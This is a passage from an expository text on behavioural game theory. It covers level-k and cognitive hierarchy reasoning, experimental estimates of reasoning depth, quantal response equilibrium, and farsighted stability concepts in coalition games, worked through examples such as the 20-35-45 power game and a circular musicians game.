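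The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models make different predictions about player 35. At level 3 and above, a level-k player 35 sees no gain in proposing a pair, because it expects player 20 to refuse. A cognitive hierarchy always includes some players 20 at level 0 or 1. With τ = 1.5, a level-3 player 35 expects player 20 to accept with probability 55%, so the proposal is worth about $3.54, compared with $1.75 in the grand coalition. In the cognitive hierarchy, proposing the pair is the best choice for player 35 at every level above 0, and most of Jandoc and Juarez's subjects proposed it when they had power 35.

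### Choosing the level-0 rule

Since the level-0 rule can reverse the answer, an analyst needs a reason for choosing it. Crawford and colleagues treat level-0 less as a kind of person than as a first impression of what others might do. On this reading, nobody has to be level-0. The rule is what level-1 players expect others to follow, and what level-2 players think level-1 players expect. Estimates of the share of actual level-0 players in level-k models are usually zero or close to it. The Poisson formula, however, always gives a positive share, which is 22% when τ = 1.5, whatever the game. Camerer and colleagues use that share partly to account for choices that no higher level would make.

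Level-0 players are usually assumed to choose at random, with two common exceptions. If some options have conspicuous labels, level-0 players may favour those. If players can send messages before they choose, level-0 senders tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe them. In a coalition game with talk beforehand, a level-1 player 20 who expected promises to be kept would therefore join a player 35 who promised to stay.

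Analysts have a good deal of freedom if they can adjust level-0 to suit each game, and Wolff (2017) tested a level-k model without that freedom. In hide-and-seek games, one player hides something in one of several labelled places and the other guesses where. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) had explained people's choices with a level-0 rule that favoured conspicuous places. Wolff ran four experiments to measure which places people found conspicuous, and the model no longer explained the behaviour when he used those measurements. A modified version, in which players choose the conspicuous option when payoffs are equal, fitted the hide-and-seek data. Neither version explained behaviour in a game where players try to avoid making the same choice.

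For the 20-35-45 game, the greedy rule's advantage is that it corresponds to a recognisable way of playing, and the random rule's is that the analyst cannot tune it. It is safest to compute predictions under both rules and trust only those they share, such as player 20's refusal at level 2.

### Games in which players watch each other move

In a game with stages, players see some of each other's moves before they choose, and those moves can contradict their beliefs about each other's levels. This problem has not come up in the illustration so far. Suppose player 20 is level-2 and certain that player 35 is level-1, but then sees player 35 propose the grand coalition. No level-1 player 35 would do that, so if player 20's belief cannot change, it contradicts what player 20 has seen.

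In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (2010), published in revised form as *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games*, Ho and Su let players' beliefs change between one play of a game and the next. They explain the model with the centipede game, in which two players take turns. The pot starts at $5. At each of four stages, the player whose turn it is can take 80% of the pot and leave 20% to the other, or pass, which doubles the pot. If both always pass, player B, who moves last, gets $16, which is 20% of the final $80 pot.

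B should take at the last stage, because taking gives B $32 (80% of $40) and passing gives only $16. Working backwards, A should therefore take at the third stage, B at the second, and A at the start. In experiments, only about 6% of subjects take at the start.

Suppose level-0 players always pass. A level-1 player B takes at the last stage, a level-2 player A at the third, a level-3 player B at the second, and a level-4 player A at the first. Each extra level ends the game one stage earlier. A level-k player therefore follows the backward solution in any game with k or fewer decision points, but may not in longer ones. This explains why people depart further from the backward solution in six-stage games than in four-stage ones.

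After each play, players in this model count how often they have met opponents of each level. If a player starts with a weight of 3 on level-1 and then meets a level-3 opponent, the belief becomes three quarters level-1 and one quarter level-3. The player then picks the level with the highest expected payoff against that mixture. Over many rounds, play moves towards the backward solution. The model fits data from centipede experiments significantly better than either backward reasoning or a level-k model without learning.

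Ho and Su chose not to let players learn within a single play. If they had, a player B who expected A to take at once but saw A pass would lower their estimate of A's level of reasoning and become more likely to pass too, which Ho and Su say generally runs counter to the observed data.

Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, do allow it. They start from the cognitive hierarchy because its players already believe in several lower levels, and can shift weight from one to another after each move. Take a level-2 player 20 with τ = 1.5, who starts out believing that 35 is level-0 with probability 40% and level-1 with probability 60%. Then 35 invites 20 to form a pair. A level-1 player 35 always does this, and a random one does it a third of the time, because it has three possible proposals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that 35 is level-0 falls to

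(0.4 × 1/3) / (0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6) = 18%.

Only a level-0 player 35 might keep player 20, and does so with probability 62.5%. After the invitation, player 20 puts the probability that 35 is level-0 at 18%, so the pair lasts with probability 18% × 62.5%, or about 11%. The invitation makes 35 less likely to be level-0, and without updating on it, player 20 would have put the chance of the pair lasting at 25%. Player 20 would have refused in either case. If 35 had proposed the grand coalition, player 20 would have concluded, without contradiction, that 35 was certainly level-0.

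Lin and Palfrey prove that the set of levels a player considers possible can only shrink as play goes on. Players in their model also take into account how their own beliefs will change later in the game.

*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* resolves the contradiction differently, using a level-k model without mixtures. In this model, players assume that an opponent has the highest level below their own that fits the moves so far. The paper suggests that this approach may suit unfamiliar situations, while the cognitive hierarchy model may suit situations in which people have already learned roughly how others play. Gill and Rosokha avoid the contradiction by applying levels to whole plans instead of single moves.

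Lin and Palfrey's model predicts that the four-stage centipede game will end earlier when people play it move by move than when they write down a plan in advance, as experimenters often ask them to do to collect more data. With written plans, player A has three options: take at the first stage, take at the third, or never take. A random player A therefore takes at the first stage a third of the time, compared with half the time when playing move by move. Because random players pass more often under written plans, higher-level players also have more reason to pass. In data that García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík had collected on four centipede games, the model predicted this difference for three games and not for the fourth, and the results matched these predictions.

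Battigalli qualifies the finding in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*. The model's predictions are the same for move-by-move play and for written plans if the list of plans is complete, with each plan giving an instruction even for stages that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A complete list for player A has four plans, two of which call for taking at the first stage, so the random player again takes there with probability one half. The predictions differ only when the experimenter merges plans that lead to the same play, as most experimenters do.

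### Errors instead of mistaken beliefs

People may also depart from equilibrium because they make mistakes, even when they judge others correctly. Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, models this. Players know the probability of each action the others might take, errors included, but do not always choose their own best reply. They choose better options more often than worse ones, usually according to the logit formula, in which the probability of an option is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's expected payoff and λ measures precision. When λ = 0, all choices are equally likely, and as λ grows, the choices approach a Nash equilibrium.

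Suppose player 35, once paired with player 20, makes a single choice: it either keeps player 20 and earns $3.18 or excludes player 20 and takes the full $5. With λ = 1 per dollar, it excludes player 20 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.82)), or 86%. Player 20 knows this, so it expects to earn 14% of $1.82, about $0.25, by accepting the invitation, compared with $1.00 by refusing. It therefore accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.75)), or 32%.

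A level-1 player 20 also accepts, but it does so because it has misjudged player 35. Learning how often player 35 excludes its partners should change the level-1 player's choice, whereas a player in a quantal response equilibrium already knows this. Raising the prize should reduce errors in the logit model, but it leaves choices in the level-k model unchanged because every payoff rises in proportion.

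Crawford and colleagues doubt that quantal response equilibrium describes how people think when they first meet a game. When players choose at the same time, each player's error rates depend on everyone else's, so a player would have to solve for all of them together. Crawford and colleagues also point out that the model's predictions are unusually sensitive to the assumed distribution of errors, which researchers mostly choose by fit and custom. Level-k predictions are sensitive to the level-0 rule instead.

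Carvalho and Santos-Pinto combine the two ideas in a model of a market where two firms each choose how much to produce, either at once or after waiting to see whether the rival has moved. A level-0 firm is equally likely to choose any of 13 quantities or to wait, so it moves early with probability 13/14. A level-1 firm therefore waits to reply to it, and two level-1 firms both wait. A level-2 firm thinks that its rival is probably waiting and commits early to a large quantity. With errors added, this model fitted experimental data better than an equilibrium model with errors did, although it failed to predict some of the exact quantities that early movers chose.

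### Why researchers seldom use level-k models for coalition games

In a level-k model, players form beliefs about what others will do and act on them. The core and the other stability tests include neither beliefs nor actions, so an analyst must specify who proposes, who votes and in what order before assigning levels. The result may depend on these rules. The 62.5% for player 20's pair, for example, depended as much on the order of proposals as on player 35's level-0 behaviour.

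Joint moves are also difficult to model. When two players leave the grand coalition together, the core requires only that both gain. In a level-k model, one may be level-1 and the other level-3, so they may agree to the same move but expect different things to follow. This happens when player 20 accepts a pair with a player 35 who plans to exclude it.

Writing out the rules can also change a coalition problem. In the circular game, Ann's favourite partner is Bo, Bo's is Cy and Cy's is Ann. Suppose that each secretly writes down one name, as the party leaders did, and only a mutual choice makes a duo. A level-1 player expects the others to write names at random and names their favourite. If all three do this, nobody matches. A level-2 Ann expects Bo to name Cy and Cy to name Ann, so she names Cy. If all three are level-2, each names their second choice, and again nobody matches. A level-3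 player names their favourite again, and the pattern repeats at higher levels.

Three musicians with the same level therefore stay alone, whatever that level is, while the short-sighted moves in the arrow diagram always lead them to some duo. If at least one of them has an odd level and at least one has an even level, exactly one duo forms. For example, Ann and Bo play together if Ann's level is odd and Bo's is even. To predict which duo will form, an analyst would need to know how levels are distributed among the actual players.

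## Estimating how many steps of reasoning people take

Which musicians pair up depends on their levels, which an analyst has to infer from their choices. This works only if people at different levels choose differently, and in coalition games they often don't. In the 20-35-45 game, for example, player 20's refusal fits several levels.

### Games that give each level its own choice

Games in which people guess a fraction of the average work better for estimating steps of reasoning. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) varied the fraction. When the target is half the average instead of two thirds, the level-1 guess falls from 33.3 to 25 and the level-2 guess from 22.2 to 12.5. People's guesses bunched around particular numbers, and the bunches moved down when the fraction fell. Duffy and Nagel (1997) classified first-round guesses in such games and put 73% of people at level 1 or 2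 and fewer than 5% at level 3.

The level-1 guess in these contests depends heavily on the level-0 rule. The level-1 choice depends on it less in the 11-20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of tokens from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. Anyone who asks for exactly one less than the other player gets 20 more. A level-0 player who ignores the opponent asks for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. A level-1 player who expects random requests also asks for 19.

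In the original 11–20 game, the best reply to 11 is 20, which restarts the sequence, so a player who requests 19 could be reasoning at level 1 or level 11. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) removed this loop by paying both players 10 extra tokens if they tie. The best reply to 11 is then 11, and each number from 19 down to 12 corresponds to a single level.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, used 16 games instead of one. In each game, a player tries to guess close to a given multiple of a partner's guess. The multiples and permitted ranges change from game to game, so each way of reasoning produces its own pattern of 16 guesses. They also recorded which payoff information their subjects looked up, a method they discuss in *Studying Strategic Thinking by Monitoring Search for Hidden Payoff Information* (2009). A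 level-1 player has no reason to look up the partner's multiple, which matters only to someone working out how the partner will choose. Most subjects understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but many had simplified ideas about how others would decide.

### Allowing for errors

People rarely hit a predicted number exactly, so the analyst looks for the level that makes a choice most likely. Suppose someone guesses 24 in the two-thirds contest. The predicted guesses are 33.3 for level 1, 22.2 for level 2 and 14.8 for level 3. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a level-2 player is about five times as likely to guess 24 as a level-1 or level-3 player. With a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is only about 1.5. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods from different games, so at the larger standard deviation it would take four such guesses to reach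 odds of five to one.

To estimate the shares in a whole population, the analyst looks for the shares and the error size that maximize

Σ_i ln [ Σ_k f_k h_k(x_i) ],

where f_k is the share of level-k players and h_k(x_i) is the likelihood that a level-k player makes person i's choice. Level 0 usually enters as random choice, so it picks up any guess that is far from every other level's prediction. A large estimated share of level 0 may therefore mean only that the model fits badly.

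An analyst can avoid assuming a level-0 rule by counting rounds of dominance. In Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, two players each guessed a whole number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer they came to a fraction of the other's guess. As in the two-thirds contest, each round of reasoning lowers the highest sensible guess. When the fraction is one half, that guess is 50 after the first round, then 25, 13 and 7. A guess of 20 therefore counts as second-order rationality. This method can overstate how many steps people take, because someone who happened to expect the other player to guess 2 would arrive at 1 after a single step.

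The table compares estimates from two-person guessing games, including those of Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015).

| Study | Opponents | Level 1 or first order | Level 3 or third order | Equilibrium, or fourth order and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford | Other subjects | 49% | 3% | 16% |
| Georganas and colleagues | Other subjects | 50% | 10% | 28% |
| Chen and colleagues | Other subjects' past choices | 48% | 4% | 16% |
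| Chen and colleagues | Rational computers | 38% | 6% | 30% |

### What people can work out and what they expect of others

The last two rows come from the same students, and the only difference is whom they were playing. An observed level mixes a person's own capacity with their beliefs about opponents. Someone who can solve the two-thirds contest completely will still guess 22 if they expect everybody else to guess 33. Write c for the largest number of steps a person can take and b for the level they expect the opponent to play. The person then plays at roughly level

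min(c, b + 1),

so an observed level is only a lower bound on capacity.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the effect of beliefs by making b as high as possible. They told 293 students in Taiwan that their opponents were computers that try to earn as much as they can, expect everyone else to do the same, and believe that everyone knows this about the computers. They did not tell the students what the computers would choose. The students played the guessing games and a four-player ring game, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. The last player in the ring has one option that is best whatever the others do, so the others can reason back from there. Each student played in all four positions.

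In both kinds of game, 72% of the students reached at least as high an order of reasoning against the computers as against other students' past choices, and fewer than 4% reached a lower order against the computers in both. People's beliefs about their opponents therefore lower the levels they show. But 38% stayed at first order in the guessing games even against computers, so limited reasoning capacity also holds many people back.

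In Alaoui and Penta's theory, a person keeps reasoning as long as the next step is worth more than the mental effort it takes, and higher stakes make each step worth more. They divided some of their 120 students in Barcelona by subject, into maths and sciences or humanities, and others by their score on a logic test. They then varied which group the opponent came from and raised the bonus for undercutting in the 11-20 game from 20 tokens (€1) to 80 (€4). Students asked for lower numbers when the bonus was larger, whoever the opponent was. Both groups also asked for lower numbers against maths students or high scorers than against humanities students or low scorers, so they evidently regarded the maths students and high scorers as the deeper thinkers.

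The effect of stakes is harder to interpret than the effect of opponents. Suppose a student thinks the opponent will ask for 19 with probability 55% and 20 with probability 45%. With a bonus of 20, asking for 19 brings 33.5 tokens on average and asking for 18 brings 29. With a bonus of 80, asking for 19 brings 60.5 and asking for 18 brings 62, so the student asks for a lower number without having reasoned any further.

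In Alaoui and Penta (2017), *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, 80 of the students then had a lesson that explained the chain of best replies all the way down to 11, before playing against students who had not had the lesson. If only their beliefs about opponents had held them back, the lesson would have changed nothing. Playing against their own group, maths students and high scorers lowered their requests by 0.71 on average, and humanities students and low scorers by 0.85. Against the other group, humanities students and low scorers lowered theirs by 1.92, while maths students and high scorers made no significant change. These results fit the formula, since capacity should matter to people who face equals or stronger opponents but not to people who expect little of their opponent. The lesson may also have nudged everyone towards low numbers, but that would not explain why maths students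 and high scorers made no significant change against the other group.

Researchers have classified language models in the same way. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Lee and Kader, 2024) found that most models reasoned less deeply than people, with OpenAI's o1 the main exception. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four newer models at depths of one to ten steps. When told the opponent's level, every model came within one step of the right depth in over 80% of trials in each game. The models' errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating best replies. When the models saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy in one game fell below 3%.

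### Opponents who may reason further

Players in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models always believe that others reason less than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, looked for people who do not believe this. Their participants played two main games and then put a value on each. In the simple game, the opponent has an option that is best whatever happens, so a participant only has to trust the opponent to take it. In the reasoning game, a participant has to predict how the opponent thinks.

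A level-k player who expects a rational opponent should value the reasoning game more than the simple one. A participant who thinks the opponent is rational but cannot follow the opponent's reasoning may prefer the simple game. Halevy and colleagues used two further games to rule out other reasons for that preference. They also allowed for many kinds of level-1 behaviour, including aiming for the highest possible payoff.

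Even so, about half of the choices did not fit reasoning in levels, rising to 64% among participants who expected a rational opponent. Each participant faced both a PhD student in economics and an undergraduate, and 72% reasoned in the same way about both. For 12%, choices fitted the levels against the undergraduate but not against the PhD student, as we would expect if cleverer opponents are harder to predict. But 16% did the reverse, so the opponent's apparent cleverness was probably not the main reason that choices did not fit.

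A player 20 who has no idea what player 35 will do can reasonably refuse the pair, because the grand coalition pays $1.00 and requires no prediction. An analyst who infers levels from coalition choices, assuming that everyone reasons in levels, would record this refusal as level-2 reasoning.

### Levels in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Researchers can also separate beliefs from capacity by asking people what they expect others to do. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, 394 students played 25 repeated games, choosing one of ten plans for each, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many others would choose each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates.

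Choices alone would not have been enough to identify a student's level of reasoning. Every level above 0 defects in a single round, so single rounds don't distinguish these levels. Whole plans are ambiguous too. A student who always defects may expect others to pick plans at random, which is level-1 reasoning, or may expect everybody to defect, which can be level-2 reasoning.

Gill and Rosokha assigned a student to a level if the student's beliefs and plan both came close enough to that level's prediction, measured by the proportion of payoff lost. Hardly any students fit a level when the allowed loss is very small, and most fit both levels when it is too large. Gill and Rosokha therefore chose the allowed loss that put the most students in exactly one level, which was 11% in the first game and 12% in the last.

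| | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Either level | Neither level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last game | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

Gill and Rosokha did not test for levels above 2, so some students in the last column may have reasoned further. Among students who fitted only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual puzzles were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had a larger effect, making students 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

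### Whether a person's level carries over between games

If levels rise with practice, and perhaps with stakes, they are not fixed traits. They could still be useful if people tended to have the same level from one game to the next. Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels were mostly consistent across similar games, but only 27% of people had the same level in two different families of games. Cerigioni and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of just 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in guessing contests.

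Chen and colleagues suspected that people's measured order of rationality differs between games because their beliefs shift, and their data partly support this. When students played against computers, 38% showed the same order in the ring and guessing games, compared with the 33% expected by chance if the two games were unrelated. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.057). Many students would match by chance because first order is so common. When students played against other students' past choices, 41% matched, compared with 40% expected by chance.

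The ranking of students was much more stable. Chen and colleagues compared students in pairs. Against computers, the same student had the higher order in both games in 41% of pairs, and the two swapped places in 12%. In the remaining pairs, the students tied in at least one game. Against past choices, the figures were 34% and 13%. If orders in the two games were unrelated, swaps would be as common as consistent rankings. An analyst can therefore say with some confidence that one person reasons further than another, but a person's level in one game is a poor predictor of their exact level in the next.

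General ability may be part of what carries over. Students who resisted tempting wrong answers in a short reasoning test tended to show higher orders of rationality, but students with better short-term memory did not. Students who did well on a task with two successive choices, where choosing well at first required anticipating their own second choice, also tended to show higher orders. So people who reason in more steps about others also tend to look further ahead.

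### What to borrow for a coalition game

The distribution of levels in a population varies less from game to game than an individual's level does. Across many games, most people are at level 1 or 2 and few are at level 3, so an analyst can use this rough pattern for a coalition game. It's also reasonable to expect people to act at higher levels when they gain experience or face opponents they think are strong.

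The level-0 rule, the exact split between levels 1 and 2, and the level of any particular player need to be measured again with the actual rules, stakes and opponents. Whether this is worth doing depends on whether the results could change the decision. In the simplified 20-35-45 game, player 35 does best to invite player 20 if there is any chance that 20 accepts. Any share of level-1 players above zero leads to the same choice, so an existing estimate is good enough.

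With a random level-0 rule, the predicted acceptance rate for player 20 is the share of level-1 players, which ranges from 38% to 50% in the guessing games above, but with a greedy level-0 rule it is zero.

An experimenter could settle this by having people play as player 20 and receive the same invitation twice, once from a person and once from a computer that they know will try to earn as much as possible. Those who accept the computer's invitation have probably not worked out what comes next, while those who refuse the computer but accept the person expect people to be less calculating. The experimenter could also ask player 20 how likely the pair is to last, and compare the answer with the 55% chance needed to make accepting worthwhile.

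## Working out the prediction for players with full foresight

Player 20 should refuse an invitation from a computer that tries to earn as much as it can. An analyst can show why, and work out what happens when all three players have full foresight, by reasoning back from the end of the game. This works because the rules of the 20-35-45 game fix who may propose and who votes. Many coalition games have no such rules, so the analyst has to examine the chains of moves that players could make.

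### Reasoning back from the end of the 20-35-45 game

The last decisions come when two players remain. As before, the stronger one then excludes the weaker and takes the whole prize, no matter who proposes first.

At the start, when all three players are present, any pair that forms will eventually leave its weaker member with nothing. Player 20 gets 20% in the grand coalition, so it refuses to join 35 or 45 and never invites them. Player 35 gets 35% in the grand coalition, so it treats 45 the same way. A stronger player would accept an invitation from a weaker one, but no weaker player sends one. Refusing is also safe for player 20, because it knows that 35 will not pair with 45 afterwards. No pair forms, so the grand coalition stands.

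If the first proposer suggests the grand coalition, it forms at once. But under these rules player 35 loses nothing by first inviting player 20 and being refused, so full foresight predicts the outcome more firmly than the opening proposal. Player 20 needs to look only two moves ahead to see that forming the pair would lead to its own exclusion.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built the model behind this game in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) to study ruling groups such as juntas and committees. Its prediction depends mainly on two assumptions, that excluded players never return and that nobody can make a binding promise about later decisions. If player 35 could sign an enforceable contract to keep the pair together, player 20 would accept 36.4% and both would gain. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that such contracts are rarely available in politics, where whoever holds power at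 the time decides. To support dividing the prize by power, they cite studies showing that parties in coalition governments receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats.

### A rule for any list of powers

Drawing out every proposal and vote becomes tedious with more players, but Acemoglu and colleagues found a shortcut. They call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to take over. The definition refers to itself, but only for smaller groups, so the analyst can start with single players and work upwards.

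1. Every single player is self-enforcing.
2. For a larger group X, list the smaller groups inside X that hold more than half of its power and are self-enforcing. Call this list M(X).
3. If the list is empty, X is self-enforcing and stays as it is. Otherwise the listed group with the least total power takes over.

In symbols, the coalition that emerges from X is

φ(X) = the group with the least total power in M(X) ∪ {X}.

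Step 3 picks the group with the least power because any two groups with a majority have a member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the group with less total power. Applying φ to all the players gives what Acemoglu and colleagues call the ultimate ruling coalition.

In the 20-35-45 game, each pair contains a player with more than half of the pair's power, so no pair is self-enforcing. Any pair is strong enough to overthrow the grand coalition but would then break up, and no single player is strong enough to overthrow it. The grand coalition is therefore self-enforcing.

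The next example has four players with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10. A group needs more than 11 of the 22 units of power to win. The player with power 10 falls just short of winning alone, and no pair is self-enforcing, so only the trios matter.

| Trio | Total power | Strongest member's part of it | Self-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 41.7% | Yes |
| 3, 4 and 10 | 17 | 58.8% | No |
| 3, 5 and 10 | 18 | 55.6% | No |
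| 4, 5 and 10 | 19 | 52.6% | No |

The three weakest players exclude the strongest and divide the prize 25%, 33.3% and 41.7%. With powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the same reasoning has the three strongest players exclude the weakest instead. The player with power 10 would hold less than half of that trio's 21 units of power, so the players with powers 4 and 7 can safely join it.

More power can therefore leave a player worse off. Suppose the player with power 10 in the first group could permanently reduce it to 4.5. The self-enforcing trio with the least power would then be 3, 4 and 4.5, and that player would receive 39% of the prize instead of nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that people might give up their guns voluntarily for this reason.

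A stricter voting rule can also hurt the players it seems to protect. Suppose a proposal in the 20-35-45 game needs more than 60% of the power to pass. In a pair with player 35, player 45 holds only 56% of the power, so neither can exclude the other and the pair is self-enforcing. Together they hold 80% of the power in the full group, so they exclude player 20, who was safe under a simple majority.

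When all members have nearly equal power and a simple majority decides, only groups of 2^k − 1 members (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on) are self-enforcing. A group of four, five or six always contains three players who together hold more than half of its power and can trust each other. In a group of seven, three players no longer hold a majority, and no group of four, five or six would hold together after taking over.

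Reasoning back from the end can leave more than one answer when several people vote. With powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, suppose that everybody expects everybody else to vote no in the first round. Nobody holds more than 11 units, so a single yes can't change the result and nobody loses by voting no. All four then stay together in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the player with power 3 gets 14% instead of the 25% available in a coalition with players 4 and 5. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid such results by requiring, roughly, that players vote as if their vote could decide the outcome. They also subtract a tiny amount from payoffs for each round of exclusion, which removes other odd equilibria.

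### Chains of moves without a fixed order

Without rules for proposing and voting, there is no last move to reason backward from. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a solution that needs no such rules, called the stable set. It is a set of outcomes such that no coalition can gain by moving directly from one outcome in the set to another, and from every outcome outside the set, some coalition can gain by moving directly into it.

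Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that a coalition could gain by moving from a stable outcome x to some y outside the set, because another coalition would then move from y to a stable outcome z and the gain would not last. Ray and Vohra (2013) recount in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that John Harsanyi objected to this in 1974. He pointed out that the members of the first coalition might prefer z to x, and might have moved to y only to provoke the move to z. In Xue's example, player 1 does this by moving from 1 to 0, so that player 2 will take them both to 10.

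Harsanyi proposed to judge a chain of moves by where it ends. An outcome z indirectly dominates an outcome x if there is a chain

x = x₀ → x₁ → … → xₘ = z

in which some coalition Sₖ has the power to make each move from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ, and every member of Sₖ prefers z to xₖ₋₁. Such a chain is a farsighted path. People who move along it compare the end with the position they are in when their turn comes, and disregard whatever they receive in between.

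In the 20-35-45 game, a one-step path leads from the grand coalition to each pair, and from each pair to its stronger member alone. But no path leads from the grand coalition to a single player, because the first step would need the agreement of a weaker player who ends up with nothing.

An analyst can now find the farsighted stable set by working backwards.

- Nobody can move from 35 alone or 45 alone, so both belong to the set.
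- A path leads from each pair to one of these two outcomes, so the pairs do not belong.
- From the grand coalition, paths lead only to pairs. It has no path into the set, so it has to belong to the set itself.

The set consists of the grand coalition, 35 alone and 45 alone. Players who start together stay together, but if 20 joined 35 by mistake, 35 would go on alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original stable set contains the same three outcomes, because no coalition can move directly from the grand coalition to 35 alone or 45 alone. The myopic stable set from the arrow diagrams leaves out the grand coalition, because short-sighted players move away from it and never return.

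Chwe (1994), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, proposed a more cautious solution called the largest consistent set. The analyst starts with all outcomes and removes x if some coalition can move from x to some y and all its members would do better than in x wherever the game might then stop. The game might stop at y, if y has not been removed, or at any remaining outcome that a farsighted path from y reaches. The analyst repeats the test on the remaining outcomes until no more drop out.

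In the 20-35-45 game, the first round eliminates the three pairs, since the stronger member of each is sure to gain by going on alone. The grand coalition remains, because player 20 could end up with nothing after leaving with player 35. The second round eliminates nothing, so the largest consistent set is the same as the farsighted stable set. Chwe intended his test to eliminate outcomes with confidence, and an outcome that survives it may still never happen.

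### Games with no stable set, and games with too many stable outcomes

The two solutions often disagree, and both can do badly in the circular game with Ann, Bo and Cy. A farsighted path leads from Ann and Bo's duo only to Bo and Cy's, from there only to Ann and Cy's, and from there only back to Ann and Bo's. A set with one duo fails because one of the other duos has no path into it. A set with two or more duos fails because a path connects two of them. Adding the trio or the three solo acts does not help, since no path leads from a duo to either. The game therefore has no farsighted stable set.

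The largest consistent set has the opposite problem, because it contains all five coalition structures, including the one where everybody plays alone and earns nothing. Ann would gain by teaming up with Bo, but Bo might then leave her for Cy and put her back at zero. She is not sure to gain, so Chwe's test does not cross out playing alone. (If a deviation only requires that one member gains and none loses, as in *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, the test leaves just the three duos.)

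That article also gives a four-player game about paying for a public good, in which an outsider benefits from what the others pay.

| Coalition structure | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 6 | None outside |
| A trio and one player alone | 4 | 8 |
| Two pairs | 5 | None outside |
| A pair and two players alone | 3 | 5.5 |
| Everyone alone | 3.5 | None outside |

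The arrangement of two pairs passes Chwe's test, even though all four players would rather be together and could move there in one step. After that move, one player might leave the group to collect 8, and the other three would drop to 4, less than the 5 they had in pairs. Each player could be one of those three, so nobody is sure to gain. This caution is hard to defend here, since it keeps all four at 5 for fear of an exit that might not happen.

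*Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* proposes a compromise that always exists, called a farsightedly stable set, a name easily confused with those of related concepts. It keeps Chwe's cautious test, but only for moves that leave the set. It also requires that a farsighted path lead into the set from every outcome outside it, and that no smaller set meet both conditions. These requirements rule out the two pairs in the public-good game. The sets that qualify are the group of four by itself and each structure with a trio by itself.

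In the circular game, any two of the three duos form such a set. An analyst therefore has three predictions, each leaving out a different duo, and no reason to prefer one prediction over the others.

### What to expect from the next player

The farsighted stable set assumes hopeful players, because a farsighted path needs only one chain that leaves the people who start it better off. Players in Chwe's test are cautious, and a single disappointing chain is enough to deter them from moving. Ray and Vohra use two variants of Xue's example to show that either attitude can be wrong. In both, player 1 can still move from *a*, where each player gets 1, to *b*, where each gets 0, and player 2 can then move to *c* or *d*.

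| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in *c* (player 1, player 2) | 10, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Payoffs in *d* (player 1, player 2) | 0, 20 | 0, 10 |
| Player 2's best move from *b* | To *d* | To *c* |
| What player 1 should do in *a* | Stay | Move |
| Is *a* in the farsighted stable set? | No | No |
| Is *a* in the largest consistent set? | Yes | Yes |

The farsighted stable set gives the wrong answer in variant 1 because its prediction depends on player 1 hoping for a move that player 2 has no reason to make. The largest consistent set gives the wrong answer in variant 2 because its prediction depends on player 1 fearing such a move. In both variants, player 1 can predict player 2's move by comparing two of player 2's payoffs.

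Dutta and Vohra (2015), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, trace such mistakes to two gaps in the definition of a farsighted path. Each coalition on the path must gain but need not make its best move, and different coalitions may expect different things to follow from the same outcome. They assign every outcome a single expected next move, or no move, and assume that everyone shares this expectation. The coalition expected to move must gain by the end and have no other move that would leave all its members better off. An outcome is stable if nobody expects a move from it and no coalition could gain by starting one, given what everyone expects to follow. In variant 1, everybody expects player 2 to choose *d*, so player 1 stays. In variant 2, everybody expects *c*, so player 1 moves.

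Even when a coalition chooses its best move, another coalition may act first and lead the game to a different outcome. In *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (2019), Ray and Vohra show that a farsighted stable set meets the stricter requirements that account for this if it has certain easily checked properties. Many farsighted stable sets have these properties, but some do not, so an analyst who uses the simpler definition should check for them.

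### Who decides what outsiders get

When players can divide money freely, a further difficulty is deciding what a move can do. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) takes the traditional approach to games with transferable utility (TU), in which members can split a coalition's worth as they like. An outcome is a division of the grand coalition's worth that gives nobody less than they could earn alone. A coalition can replace one division with another if its members' payoffs in the new division add up to no more than the coalition's worth.

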